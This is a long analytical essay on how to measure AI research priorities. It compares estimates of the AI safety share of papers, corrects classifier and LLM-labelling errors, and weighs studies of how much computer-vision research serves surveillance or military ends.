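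By Silva and Oduro's count, the share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The share about attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60% over the same years. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 18% to under 1%.

The starting point of these trends is uncertain, though, because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, and 56% of them is 19 papers. In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was instead the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the two teams distinguished safety from reliability differently. Silva and Oduro found 127 papers on adversarial robustness at ten venues, fewer than half as many as the tracker found at three.

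### Safety work that never goes to a conference

Many safety researchers would say these conferences are the wrong place to look, because so much safety work appears only as workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts. The tracker's team calls this an important limitation. They offer their figures as a measure of how far safety has spread into mainstream AI research, and warn against reading them as a survey of the safety field.

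The tracker's own data support the objection. The team searched the safety papers for links to a list of organisations, training programmes and funders that specialise in safety or do a lot of it, including the big AI companies. They found a link in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could obtain. The proportion has fallen from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The team estimates that the search missed about 10% of links, too few to change the result much. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations. If those organisations publish their work on control or scheming mainly as reports and blog posts, they could be doing a lot of work on these topics even though almost none of it appears in the table above.

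The effect on safety's share is less clear. Leaving out safety work lowers the share only if safety researchers skip conferences more often than other AI researchers do. Companies also leave much of their capabilities research unpublished. An analyst who added every safety post and report to the numerator but nothing to the denominator would overestimate the share.

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't passed peer review and because many later appear as conference papers, which risks counting the same work twice. ETO includes preprints and tries to merge the duplicates, which should reduce double counting but doesn't address the lack of peer review.

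The objection is strong for the rare topics. Silva and Oduro write that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output, and their numbers support this. But those numbers don't show that almost nobody studies these risks, because they leave out reports and posts.

### Do bias and discrimination belong in the count?

The studies disagree most about research on bias, discrimination and similar harms. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, an account of ETO's first estimate, noted that the meaning of AI safety had widened beyond threats to humanity's survival. Some people in the field welcomed this and others criticised it.

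The case for a wide category starts from the ordinary meaning of "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree with that definition, but it includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power, which people in the field often treat as marginal or as somebody else's job. On this view, a narrow count covers only the topics that one community of researchers usually studies, and AI safety is a much larger subject.

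Silva and Oduro argue that AI companies' safety policies influence which tests people build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. The policies specify which findings oblige a company to act, and nearly all of them concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few require action on racial discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Yet discrimination by AI is already well documented, as with a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care.

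Safety measures can themselves cause this sort of harm. Silva and Oduro cite papers which found that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, work against speakers of African American English. The researchers presented that work as ethics. Of the 254 papers in the collection that focused on race, only 3 had abstracts that described racial harm in the language of safety, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as representative of all humanity. They conclude that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends on who is harmed, and little on how severe the harm is.

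Their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics, which partly explains why the safety class contains little research on race. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract and where the papers appeared, neither of which depends on the class. Those checks are good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Only 11% of the safety papers mention any kind of harm to people, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and about 1% of the safety papers study human participants. Researchers who measure models and rarely study people would seldom mention race, whatever they believed about whose harm matters.

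The usual argument for a narrow category is that the most severe risks matter most. Silva and Oduro quote two well-known scientists in order to disagree with them. Geoffrey Hinton said that AI overtaking and replacing humanity was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. Someone who holds this view will want to know how much research goes to the largest risks, which a broad share doesn't show. ETO's figure would still be 2% if nearly all of that work were on fairness and image classifiers and almost none on catastrophe.

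That is also a good reason to measure the two separately, whichever side is right about severity. Silva and Oduro disagree with the narrow definition of what safety should mean, but they used it for their count because it is the one companies act on, and they needed it to show what it leaves out.

Roytburg and Miller describe a practical dispute behind the one over words. Ethics researchers complain that speculative disasters draw money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Roytburg and Miller think the two camps need each other, and point out that both worry about systems nobody can understand and about how people can supervise them. But they found that 83% of co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp. Their method inflates that figure somewhat,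 because they assigned authors to camps by the papers they had written, and co-authors share at least one paper.

Counting Silva and Oduro's ethics papers as safety would raise the 2020 share from 0.5% to 5.1% and the 2025 share from 6.4% to 12.4%. The share would then have grown less than threefold between those years, instead of thirteenfold.

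## How accurate is the sorting?

Different definitions explain much of the gap between these shares, but a classifier can also apply a definition wrongly. False positives are a particular risk for ETO's 2% because they distort the share of a rare category most.

### How ETO trained and tested its safety classifier

The 2,806 articles that ETO's staff labelled by hand came from a pool of articles that might concern safety. The pool included AI articles from ETO's corpus and recent work from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety research often appears. The staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles, then used 15% of the combined collection to write rules, 15% to test the results (the validation set) and 70% to train the classifier.

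A rule might vote for safety whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example" and otherwise cast no vote. Of ETO's 83 rules, 69 matched words or dates, and the other 14 relied on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the articles set aside for writing them. About five rules voted on the average article, and votes conflicted on about a tenth of articles.

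Software combined the votes into one label per article, called "weak" because nobody has read the article to check it. ETO trained a simple statistical model on these labels, which saved a lot of reading, but the model can reproduce any bias in the rules. The rules about dates are a particular concern. If they count a recent date as evidence of safety research, the classifier will find more safety research in recent years partly because of the articles' dates, and the growth that ETO reports will be too steep.

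On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3%. ETO also gives a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles. The F1 for the others must therefore be 88.7%, since 76.3 and 88.7 average 82.5. Only one mix of articles fits all of these figures. Per 1,000 validation articles, it is:

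| | Staff: safety | Staff: other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: safety | 246 | 91 | 337 |
| Classifier: other | 62 | 601 | 663 |
| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation articles were about safety. Per 1,000 validation articles, the classifier wrongly labelled 91 of the 692 others as safety, a false-positive rate of about 13%. The actual validation set was probably smaller than 1,000. If the hand-labelled articles were split evenly among the three parts, it held about 420 of them, including about 130 on safety, so chance alone could put the measured recall off by seven points either way.

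People found the task difficult too. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the first set on 75% of them. If both groups marked 31% of the articles as safety, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.42. The classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles, a higher rate than the second group's. Careful readers would probably disagree about some of the articles it appears to get wrong.

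### Correcting a share for known errors

An observed share has two parts: the documents that belong and that the classifier found, and the documents that don't belong but that it labelled anyway. In symbols, observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

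*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In machine learning it is also called "adjusted count", and *AuAu* (2026) uses it under that name to correct labels from a language model. The result is unstable if recall is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

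Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find reports of randomised trials among 6,377 medical records. People also checked every record and found that 210, or 3.3%, were reports of trials. The model found all 210 but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the other records. In total it flagged 1,080 records, or 16.9%, about five times the true share. The formula corrects this to (16.9 − 14.1) / (100 − 14.1), which is 3.3%. It is bound to work here, because the error rates come from the same records.

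Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but even a few can distort the measured share of a rare category. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a similar medical task, giving them 100 abstracts at a time. False-positive rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those error rates, if a category's true share were 2%, GPT-5 would label about 4% of papers as belonging to it and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly 9%.

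The correction can also be large outside medicine. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) adjusted a model's labels for UK police logs based on human review, which lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%.

### Why ETO's accuracy figures can't correct its 2%

With ETO's figures, the formula gives (2.0 − 13.1) / (79.8 − 13.1), or about −17%, which is impossible for a share. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 13% would label about 13% of AI articles as safety even if none were, yet ETO's labelled only 2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected share to zero in such cases, which here would mean that nobody publishes safety research.

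The false-positive rate must therefore be far lower across the whole corpus than in the validation set. That is plausible, because ETO chose the hand-labelled articles from places where safety research was likely to appear, so many of the articles that didn't qualify probably came close. Most AI articles, such as one on spotting crop disease, are easier to reject. Because the validation set doesn't resemble the corpus, its published accuracy can't be used to correct the 2% figure.

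The observed share does put a ceiling on the false-positive rate, which can't be much above 2%. For articles with a Chinese author the ceiling is about 1.5%, since that is the share of them that ETO counts as safety. Lower rates than these still make a large difference, as the table shows for an observed share of 2% and a recall of 79.8%:

| False-positive rate | True share | Labelled articles that are really about safety |
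|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |

Rounding also affects shares this small. ETO's later counts for 2017 to 2022 give an observed share of 2.33%, which would make the three true shares 2.8%, 2.3% and 1.7%.

Precision depends on how common the category is and how hard the other articles are to reject. Both differ between the validation set and the corpus, so multiplying the observed share by precision and dividing by recall, which gives 1.8%, is not a reliable correction. Recall may differ as well, because a safety article in a nursing journal may use none of the phrases that ETO's rules match. If recall across the corpus were 60% and the false-positive rate 0.5%, the true share would be 2.5%. ETO's count is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 3%.

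Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, met the same problem when measuring how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. In their example, 0.1% of views really go to such content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, so about half of what the model flags breaks no rules. They apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured share, so the threshold for a 2% share would be 0.2%. They also warn against estimating error rates from whatever labelled examples are convenient, and draw their test items the same way as the items they measure.

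False positives probably matter less in the conference counts. The tracker of three machine-learning conferences labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. At that rate, false positives would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the 8.3% share for 2026. But the rate may have risen, because language-model papers that only resemble safety research were rare in 2019.

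### What would settle it

The best remedy is to have people label a random sample of all AI articles. But a sample of 2,500 would contain only about 50 safety articles, and the estimated safety share would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

Sampling the accepted and rejected articles separately is more efficient. Suppose people read 500 articles that ETO's classifier labelled as safety and find that 75% belong, then read 2,000 that it rejected and find that 0.5% should have been accepted. The true share is then about 2.0% (2% × 75% plus 98% × 0.5%), with a margin of about 0.3 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rejected articles, because there are so many that 1 mistake in 200 adds half a point to the share.

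*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) checked both the papers that its model had accepted as biology and those that it had rejected. Readers who could not see the model's labels agreed with 95% of the acceptances and 89% of the rejections. Checking only the accepted papers would have missed the higher error rate among the rejected ones.

A related method, prediction-powered inference, takes the share of the whole collection that the model puts in a category and adjusts it by the average gap between the human and model labels in a random sample. If the model puts 2.0% of the collection and 2.2% of the sample in the category, and people put 1.9% of the sample there, the estimate is 1.7%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) cautions that no formula can predict when this will beat simply labelling more documents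 by hand. The method may work better if the analyst uses the model's probability for each label, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) proposes, instead of reducing it to yes or no.

Outsiders could run such a test on most of ETO's data, because ETO publishes its safety label for AI articles in the OpenAlex catalogue. CSET has already done something similar for newer topics. To find research on developing large language models, Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper's title and abstract in one sentence and then classify the summary. On a random sample labelled by people, precision was 88% and recall 100%. For research on designing and making chips, recall was only 73%. ETO's *New features* describes the results as on par with its earlier methods. The safety label still comes from the classifier trained on the 83 rules.

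### Checking one language model with another

Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek models for their count, which put safety at 3.1% of papers from ten conferences. To check it, they gave samples of the papers to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, with the same instructions. They used 400 papers to test the first stage, which picks out possible safety or ethics research, and 454 to test the second, which judges how central that concern is to each paper. They then weighted the results to represent the whole collection.

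The models agreed on 98% of the keep-or-drop decisions, with a kappa of 0.89. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all papers, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%, so the choice of model hardly affects this stage. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper or a side note, with 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.46. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025), a review of language models in research on science, similarly found them more dependable for broad fields than for fine distinctions.

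Kappa is low here partly because both models gave most papers the same label, an effect known as the kappa paradox. DeepSeek passed 77% of the papers at this stage, and the published figures imply that Gemma passed about 91%. Two sorters passing papers at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time. The models agreed 85% of the time, which is 13 points above chance out of a possible 28, giving a kappa of 0.46. If each had passed half of the papers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

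Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. If sorters pass an average fraction p of the papers, that estimate is 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as one label becomes dominant. With p at 84%, chance agreement is only 27%, and AC1 is 0.79.

For estimating a share, it matters most whether the models' disagreements cancel out, and neither statistic measures this. If each model passes ten papers that the other rejects, their shares are identical. At Silva and Oduro's second stage, Gemma's pass rate was about 14 points higher than DeepSeek's and the models disagreed on only 15% of papers, so nearly all the disputed papers were ones that Gemma passed and DeepSeek rejected. Using Gemma's labels would have increased the combined number of safety and ethics papers by almost a fifth. The safety share could have reached at most 4.6%, if every safety candidate had passed.

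One of the two authors read the disputed papers and agreed with DeepSeek on 29 of 34 at this stage, which supports the lower count. At the first stage, the author agreed with DeepSeek on only 12 of 30. DeepSeek should have dropped the other 18, but these errors matter less because the second stage could still remove those papers.

### Mistakes that models share

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed. The first stage dropped about 61,000 papers. If both models were wrong about 1% of them, the study would have lost about 600 safety and ethics papers, and comparing the models would not have revealed any of them.

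Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Taking a vote among models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

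Each paper is either kept or dropped, so two models that misjudge the same paper will agree on it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much models' errors overlap. On forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If two sorting models each misplaced 5% of papers and their errors were correlated to that degree, they would both be wrong on about 4% of papers and still agree on about 98%. Two models that each misplaced 1% of papers independently would also agree on about 98%, so Silva and Oduro's agreement figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

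Comparing the results with another team's labels is a more independent test. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's first stage had put only 27% of these under safety, with 10% under ethics, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The reliability share reflects the narrower definition of safety. Silva and Oduro explain that the papers under general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, so Roytburg and Miller probably misclassified some of them.

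### When people disagree as well

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) questions. The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts by the same written rules. Apart from one old model, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers.

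Clearer instructions for one task raised agreement among the researchers from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, and most of the recent models improved too. The researchers had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team might have beaten the models. Still, a disagreement between a model and a person is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, from the share with every ambiguous text counted outside the category to the share with all of them counted inside. ETO's double-labelled articles show how wide the range can be. If each group marked 31% of the 256 articles as safety, the range runs from about 18%, the share marked by both groups, to about 44%, the share marked by at least one. The range for the whole corpus would be much narrower, because most AI articles are clearly safety research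 or clearly not.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used labels from 18 models to test 2,361 social science hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, an analyst could make one appear by choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Analysts who publish the share of AI research serving each purpose can guard against this by fixing their prompt in advance and reporting every version they tried.

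Baumann and colleagues found the most errors where the evidence was close to the threshold for statistical significance, so small differences between shares are the least trustworthy. The rise in safety's share that Silva and Oduro report, from 0.5% to 6.4%, is too large for ordinary sorting errors to explain. Their finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025 is much less secure across all ten conferences, because safety led by only 69 papers out of 20,160 and the two models probably disagreed about the main goal of several hundred. The finding is much more secure at the seven conferences on machine learning and language technology, where safety led by 1,255 papers to 836.

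## How much AI research serves military or surveillance ends?

Two studies of computer vision produced very different figures because they drew their papers from different places and counted different things. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), a CSET study, found that about 5.5% of computer-vision papers concerned the surveillance of people. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), a close reading of 100 papers and 100 patents, found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Errors in classifying papers are far too small to explain the gap.

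Neither study measured military research directly. Analysts studying it have looked at which companies sponsor conferences, where authors work and who funds them. These indicators are more reliable evidence of ties to armed forces than of what the research is for.

### Counting surveillance tasks

Acharya and colleagues used CSET's classifiers to select about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They then sorted the papers by task, meaning the specific problem each paper addresses. They trained a model called SciREX on data from Papers With Code, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, and used it to identify the tasks in each title and abstract.

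The team reviewed the hundred most common tasks of 2019 and the fastest-growing tasks. Six of them could help someone watch a population: face recognition, person re-identification (recognising the same person in different footage), action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. The team then searched for synonyms and sub-tasks until it found no new ones, which produced 39 terms. A paper counted as surveillance research if SciREX found any of these terms among its tasks.

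About 14,000 papers qualified as visual surveillance research, and their share of computer-vision research stayed fairly stable over the five years. In 2019 that share was 4% in the United States and the European Union, 6% in China, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China produced 42% of the world's visual surveillance research that year, mainly because it produced so much computer-vision research overall.

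The list is deliberately narrow. It omits vehicle tracking and image denoising, which can clean up wedding photos as well as security footage. It also omits general phrases such as "video surveillance" and "public safety", though the share would have stayed below 7% with them included. The most important omission is general-purpose work such as object detection, which appears in roughly half of computer-vision papers. The most-cited paper on person re-identification in 2019 described a system that tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket, and suggested that most of the recent progress had come from general methods for training neural networks. A count of surveillance tasks therefore misses much of the research that improves surveillance.

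The list also includes plenty of harmless work. Face recognition can tag friends in holiday photos, and crowd counting can show a shop how busy it is. The 5.5% is the share of papers on tasks suited to surveillance, whether or not their authors intended that use.

Computer vision made up about 30% of AI papers in 2019, so the six tasks accounted for about 1.6% of AI research. In China, where computer vision made up 39%, the six tasks accounted for about 2.3%. Neither estimate covers surveillance through speech, text or phone records.

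### Following papers into patents

To see where computer vision research ends up, Kalluri and colleagues collected papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the most influential conference in the field, and used a citation database to find patents that cite them. A manual check found that more than 99% of these links were correct and that they captured 78% of the actual citations. A citation shows that a paper is relevant to an invention, but not that the inventor built on the paper or that anyone made the product.

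For the close reading, the team randomly selected pairs of documents from the 2010s, each a paper and a patent that cites it. Six people, some from computer vision and some from other fields, read the documents line by line, including the figures. They labeled each document with the most specific kind of human data it involved.

| What the technology analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parts of the body, such as faces or eyes | 35% | 27% |
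| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" or similar | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the 90% and 86%. With a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval (a range built to include the true share 19 times in 20) runs from about 83% to 94% for the papers and from about 78% to 91% for the patents. The gap between papers and patents could easily be due to chance, and the share of papers on purely non-human subjects could be as high as 5%. But sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between 90% and 5.5%.

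These ranges don't account for uncertainty in the labels. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers discussed any differences until they agreed on a label. This process doesn't measure how often they disagreed at first.

The team also ran an automated count on the full collection of more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. During the close reading, they noted words that suggested surveillance. For each word, they checked ten patents containing it, then dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its abstract or body contained any of the 57 remaining words or phrases.

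Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited by patents, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers, so the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

This automated count is much weaker evidence than the close reading. Its word list includes "surveillance" and "prison", but also "hand", "office", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent for sorting fruit might be counted because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". Checking ten patents per word is only a rough safeguard, because if a word was misleading in one patent out of ten, a random sample of ten would contain no misleading patents about a third of the time.

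A paper also counts if just one surveillance patent cites it, so papers cited by many patents are more likely to count. About half of all the patents contained a listed word. If each patent independently had a 50% chance of containing one, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of counting and a paper with three would have an 88% chance.

Kalluri and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, partly because for a few patents they could search only the abstract. The missing citation links also exclude some surveillance patents from the counts. Nobody has measured whether these omissions outweigh the false matches.

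### Why both figures can be right

| | Acharya and colleagues | Kalluri and colleagues' close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | About 260,000 English-language vision papers, 2015–2019 | 100 papers from one leading conference in the 2010s, all with a citing patent |
| Evidence | Task names in titles and abstracts | Full text and figures |
| What counts | Six tasks that suit surveillance | Any data about people or the places they use |
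| Share | 5.5% | 90% |

Most of the gap comes from how the two studies classify papers. For example, one paper in Kalluri and colleagues' sample describes how to divide a scene into objects and illustrates the method with a picture of an office. Kalluri and colleagues put it in their category for places people use, while Acharya and colleagues would have treated the same task as general-purpose.

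Kalluri and colleagues would count the imaginary drone paper because its example is finding people after floods. Acharya and colleagues would count it only if its abstract named a listed task such as "person detection".

The choice of papers probably widens the gap. Companies patent what they hope to sell, and many products that use cameras have to deal with people. A paper on the geometry of lenses may never be cited by a patent. Suppose 60% of a conference's papers without citing patents involved human data, compared with 90% of those with citing patents. If the two groups were the same size, the share for the whole conference would be 75%. Drawing paper–patent pairs at random can also favour papers that many patents cite, since each citation creates another pair.

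News coverage has sometimes treated the 90% as a measure of purpose. Scimex said in the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!* that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people". Kalluri and colleagues described uses of the technology, from personalised advertising to patrolling borders, but gave no percentage for each use. Their 90% would be the same if all of those papers were about helping cars avoid pedestrians.

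### Is all data about people surveillance?

That example also raises the obvious objection that their definition is too broad. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and few people would call this surveillance. The objection is even stronger for an office photograph with nobody in it.

Kalluri and colleagues took their definition of surveillance from surveillance studies, where it means gathering or attending to any data that someone could connect to a person. Scholars in that field argue that the possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. On this view, street cameras that can recognise people change how those people behave, whatever the cameras' owners intend.

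They also argue that the results can't be dismissed as misuse that researchers could never have foreseen, because the analysis relied on what authors and inventors wrote about their own work. They also looked for technology that left all the data under the control of the person it described, and found none in the 200 documents.

Their most persuasive argument is that researchers often use "object" to include people. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the objects. Myra Cheng, a co-author of the study, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this wording makes it easier for researchers to separate their methods from the consequences for people. Because of it, Acharya and colleagues, who searched only titles and abstracts,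 must also have missed some papers about watching people. Jathan Sadowski, who wrote a commentary to accompany the *Nature* paper, agreed that the results reveal close ties between academic research and surveillance by armed forces, police and companies, according to Nature Asia.

Still, a category that covers nine-tenths of a field is of little use for measuring where the field's effort goes. Most photographs and videos show people or places that people use, so most image and video research would count even if no researcher cared about surveillance. The narrower finding that 71% of the papers dealt with bodies or body parts is more informative, though it also includes the pedestrian detector. The better estimate for the share of vision research on tasks designed to identify, track or read people is 5.5% to 7%, which is probably somewhat low because some papers call people objects.

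### Companies that sponsor the conferences

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied the companies that sponsor vision research. They collected sponsor lists from 36 meetings of the three leading vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. After removing duplicates and sponsors outside the technology business, such as universities, publishers and public bodies, they had 469 companies and research institutes.

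The researchers first searched each sponsor's website for military or surveillance products. If they found none, they searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance", and looked for solid evidence such as news reports or funding records. Finally, they checked the sponsors against six databases of companies involved in weapons, military services or surveillance. One researcher did most of the labelling, and the other reviewed every surveillance label.

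The study found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15%), or 44% in total. A sponsor with both kinds of tie counted only as military, so the share with surveillance ties must be higher than 15%. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

Of the 228 American sponsors, 38% had the military label and 13% the surveillance label, compared with 9% and 31% of the 64 Chinese sponsors. Part of this difference may arise because Garcia and Katirai, as they acknowledge, relied on English-language documents, which probably mention fewer of the Chinese army's contracts than of the Pentagon's. If they missed the military contract of a Chinese company with both kinds of tie, the company would keep the surveillance label.

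The 44% figure counts sponsors, so it doesn't measure the share of vision research that serves military or surveillance ends. Sponsors don't commission the papers at a conference, and many of the papers come from universities. The count also gives every company equal weight, whether it makes missiles or is a conglomerate with a single defence contract, and whether it sponsored one meeting or ten. Garcia and Katirai make the more modest argument that sponsors can influence a field through money, recruitment and product displays. They accept that their data can't show that sponsorship caused any particular military use.

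Two of their cases show how much a project's stated aim can differ from its sponsor's business. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company, paid for the prizes in a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. The organisers presented the work as good for society, and an analyst who sorted research by stated aim would classify it that way. But AnyVision's main clients include Israeli authorities, who use its systems in the occupied Palestinian territories, and more accurate recognition of darker faces would improve surveillance there. In the other case, a NATO science programme funded research on finding buried landmines with drones and cameras. Clearing mines saves civilian lives, but an army could use the same methods to advance through a minefield.

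### Authors who work for armed forces

An author's employer is a more direct sign of military involvement. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) counted about 55,300 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author in the army, the national police or the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The army was responsible for most of them.

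Of these papers, 93% appeared only in CNKI, a database of Chinese-language publications. An analyst who searched only English-language sources would have found about 3,700 of them. English-language counts of AI research, including ETO's, therefore miss nearly all the work that Chinese security forces publish.

Calculating what share the 55,300 papers make up requires a count of all Chinese AI papers, including those written in Chinese. A keyword search by Schoeberl and colleagues for CSET found 2.49 million AI papers worldwide since 2010, of which 44%, or about 1.1 million, had a Chinese affiliation. The security forces' papers would be roughly 5% of these. The 1.1 million includes papers published after 2019, which makes this share too low, but Murdick and colleagues accepted papers with an AI keyword anywhere in the full text, which makes it too high.

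In a follow-up study, CSET reported that AI made up 19% of the papers from army-run universities in 2020, and 32% of those with authors at the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. These figures are easy to confuse with the percentages above, but they measure AI's share of the organisations' research, not the organisations' share of AI research.

AI research by military employees doesn't always serve a military purpose. About 12% of the security forces' AI papers had authors at military hospitals or other medical organisations. Searches by topic also include medical research. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) lists military medicine and psychological disorders among its subject's main themes.

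Counting by employer also misses military work at civilian institutions. Seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence belong to China's industry ministry, and most of their students are civilians. Yet a CSET study of procurement found that they were among the organisations that won the most AI contracts from the Chinese military. They published 7,583 AI papers in 2018, while the security forces averaged about 5,500 a year over the decade. Including the Seven Sons could more than double the military count, but much of their research might be civilian.

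In *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, Probasco and Toney (2024) found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with an author at a US Defense Department organisation or an affiliated research centre. That is less than 1% of the papers in the OpenAlex catalogue that list an author. The count covers every field of research, with no separate figure for AI. The Air Force published the most papers, followed by military health institutions, which published more than the Army or the Navy.

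Comparing this 1% with China's 5% would be misleading, because the American figure is a share of the world's research in all fields, while the Chinese one is a share of Chinese AI research. Counting research by employer also captures more of the Chinese army's work, because the army runs more than thirty universities of its own. The US Defense Department sends more than half of its basic research budget to universities, whose researchers normally list the university as their employer.

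### Defence funders in the acknowledgements

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, so acknowledgements could reveal the American research that counts based on authors' employers miss. But the databases that collect this information are incomplete. Probasco and Toney did not use OpenAlex's funding data because authors report funding inconsistently and OpenAlex holds little of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* had funder data for only about a third of the papers it examined.

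Suppose an analyst has 1,000 AI papers and finds funder data for 333 of them, 20 of which name a defence agency. Defence funding appears in 2% of all the papers, but in 6% of those with funder data. The 2% is too low if any of the other 667 papers had defence funding. The 6% could be too high or too low, because papers with funder data may differ from the rest.

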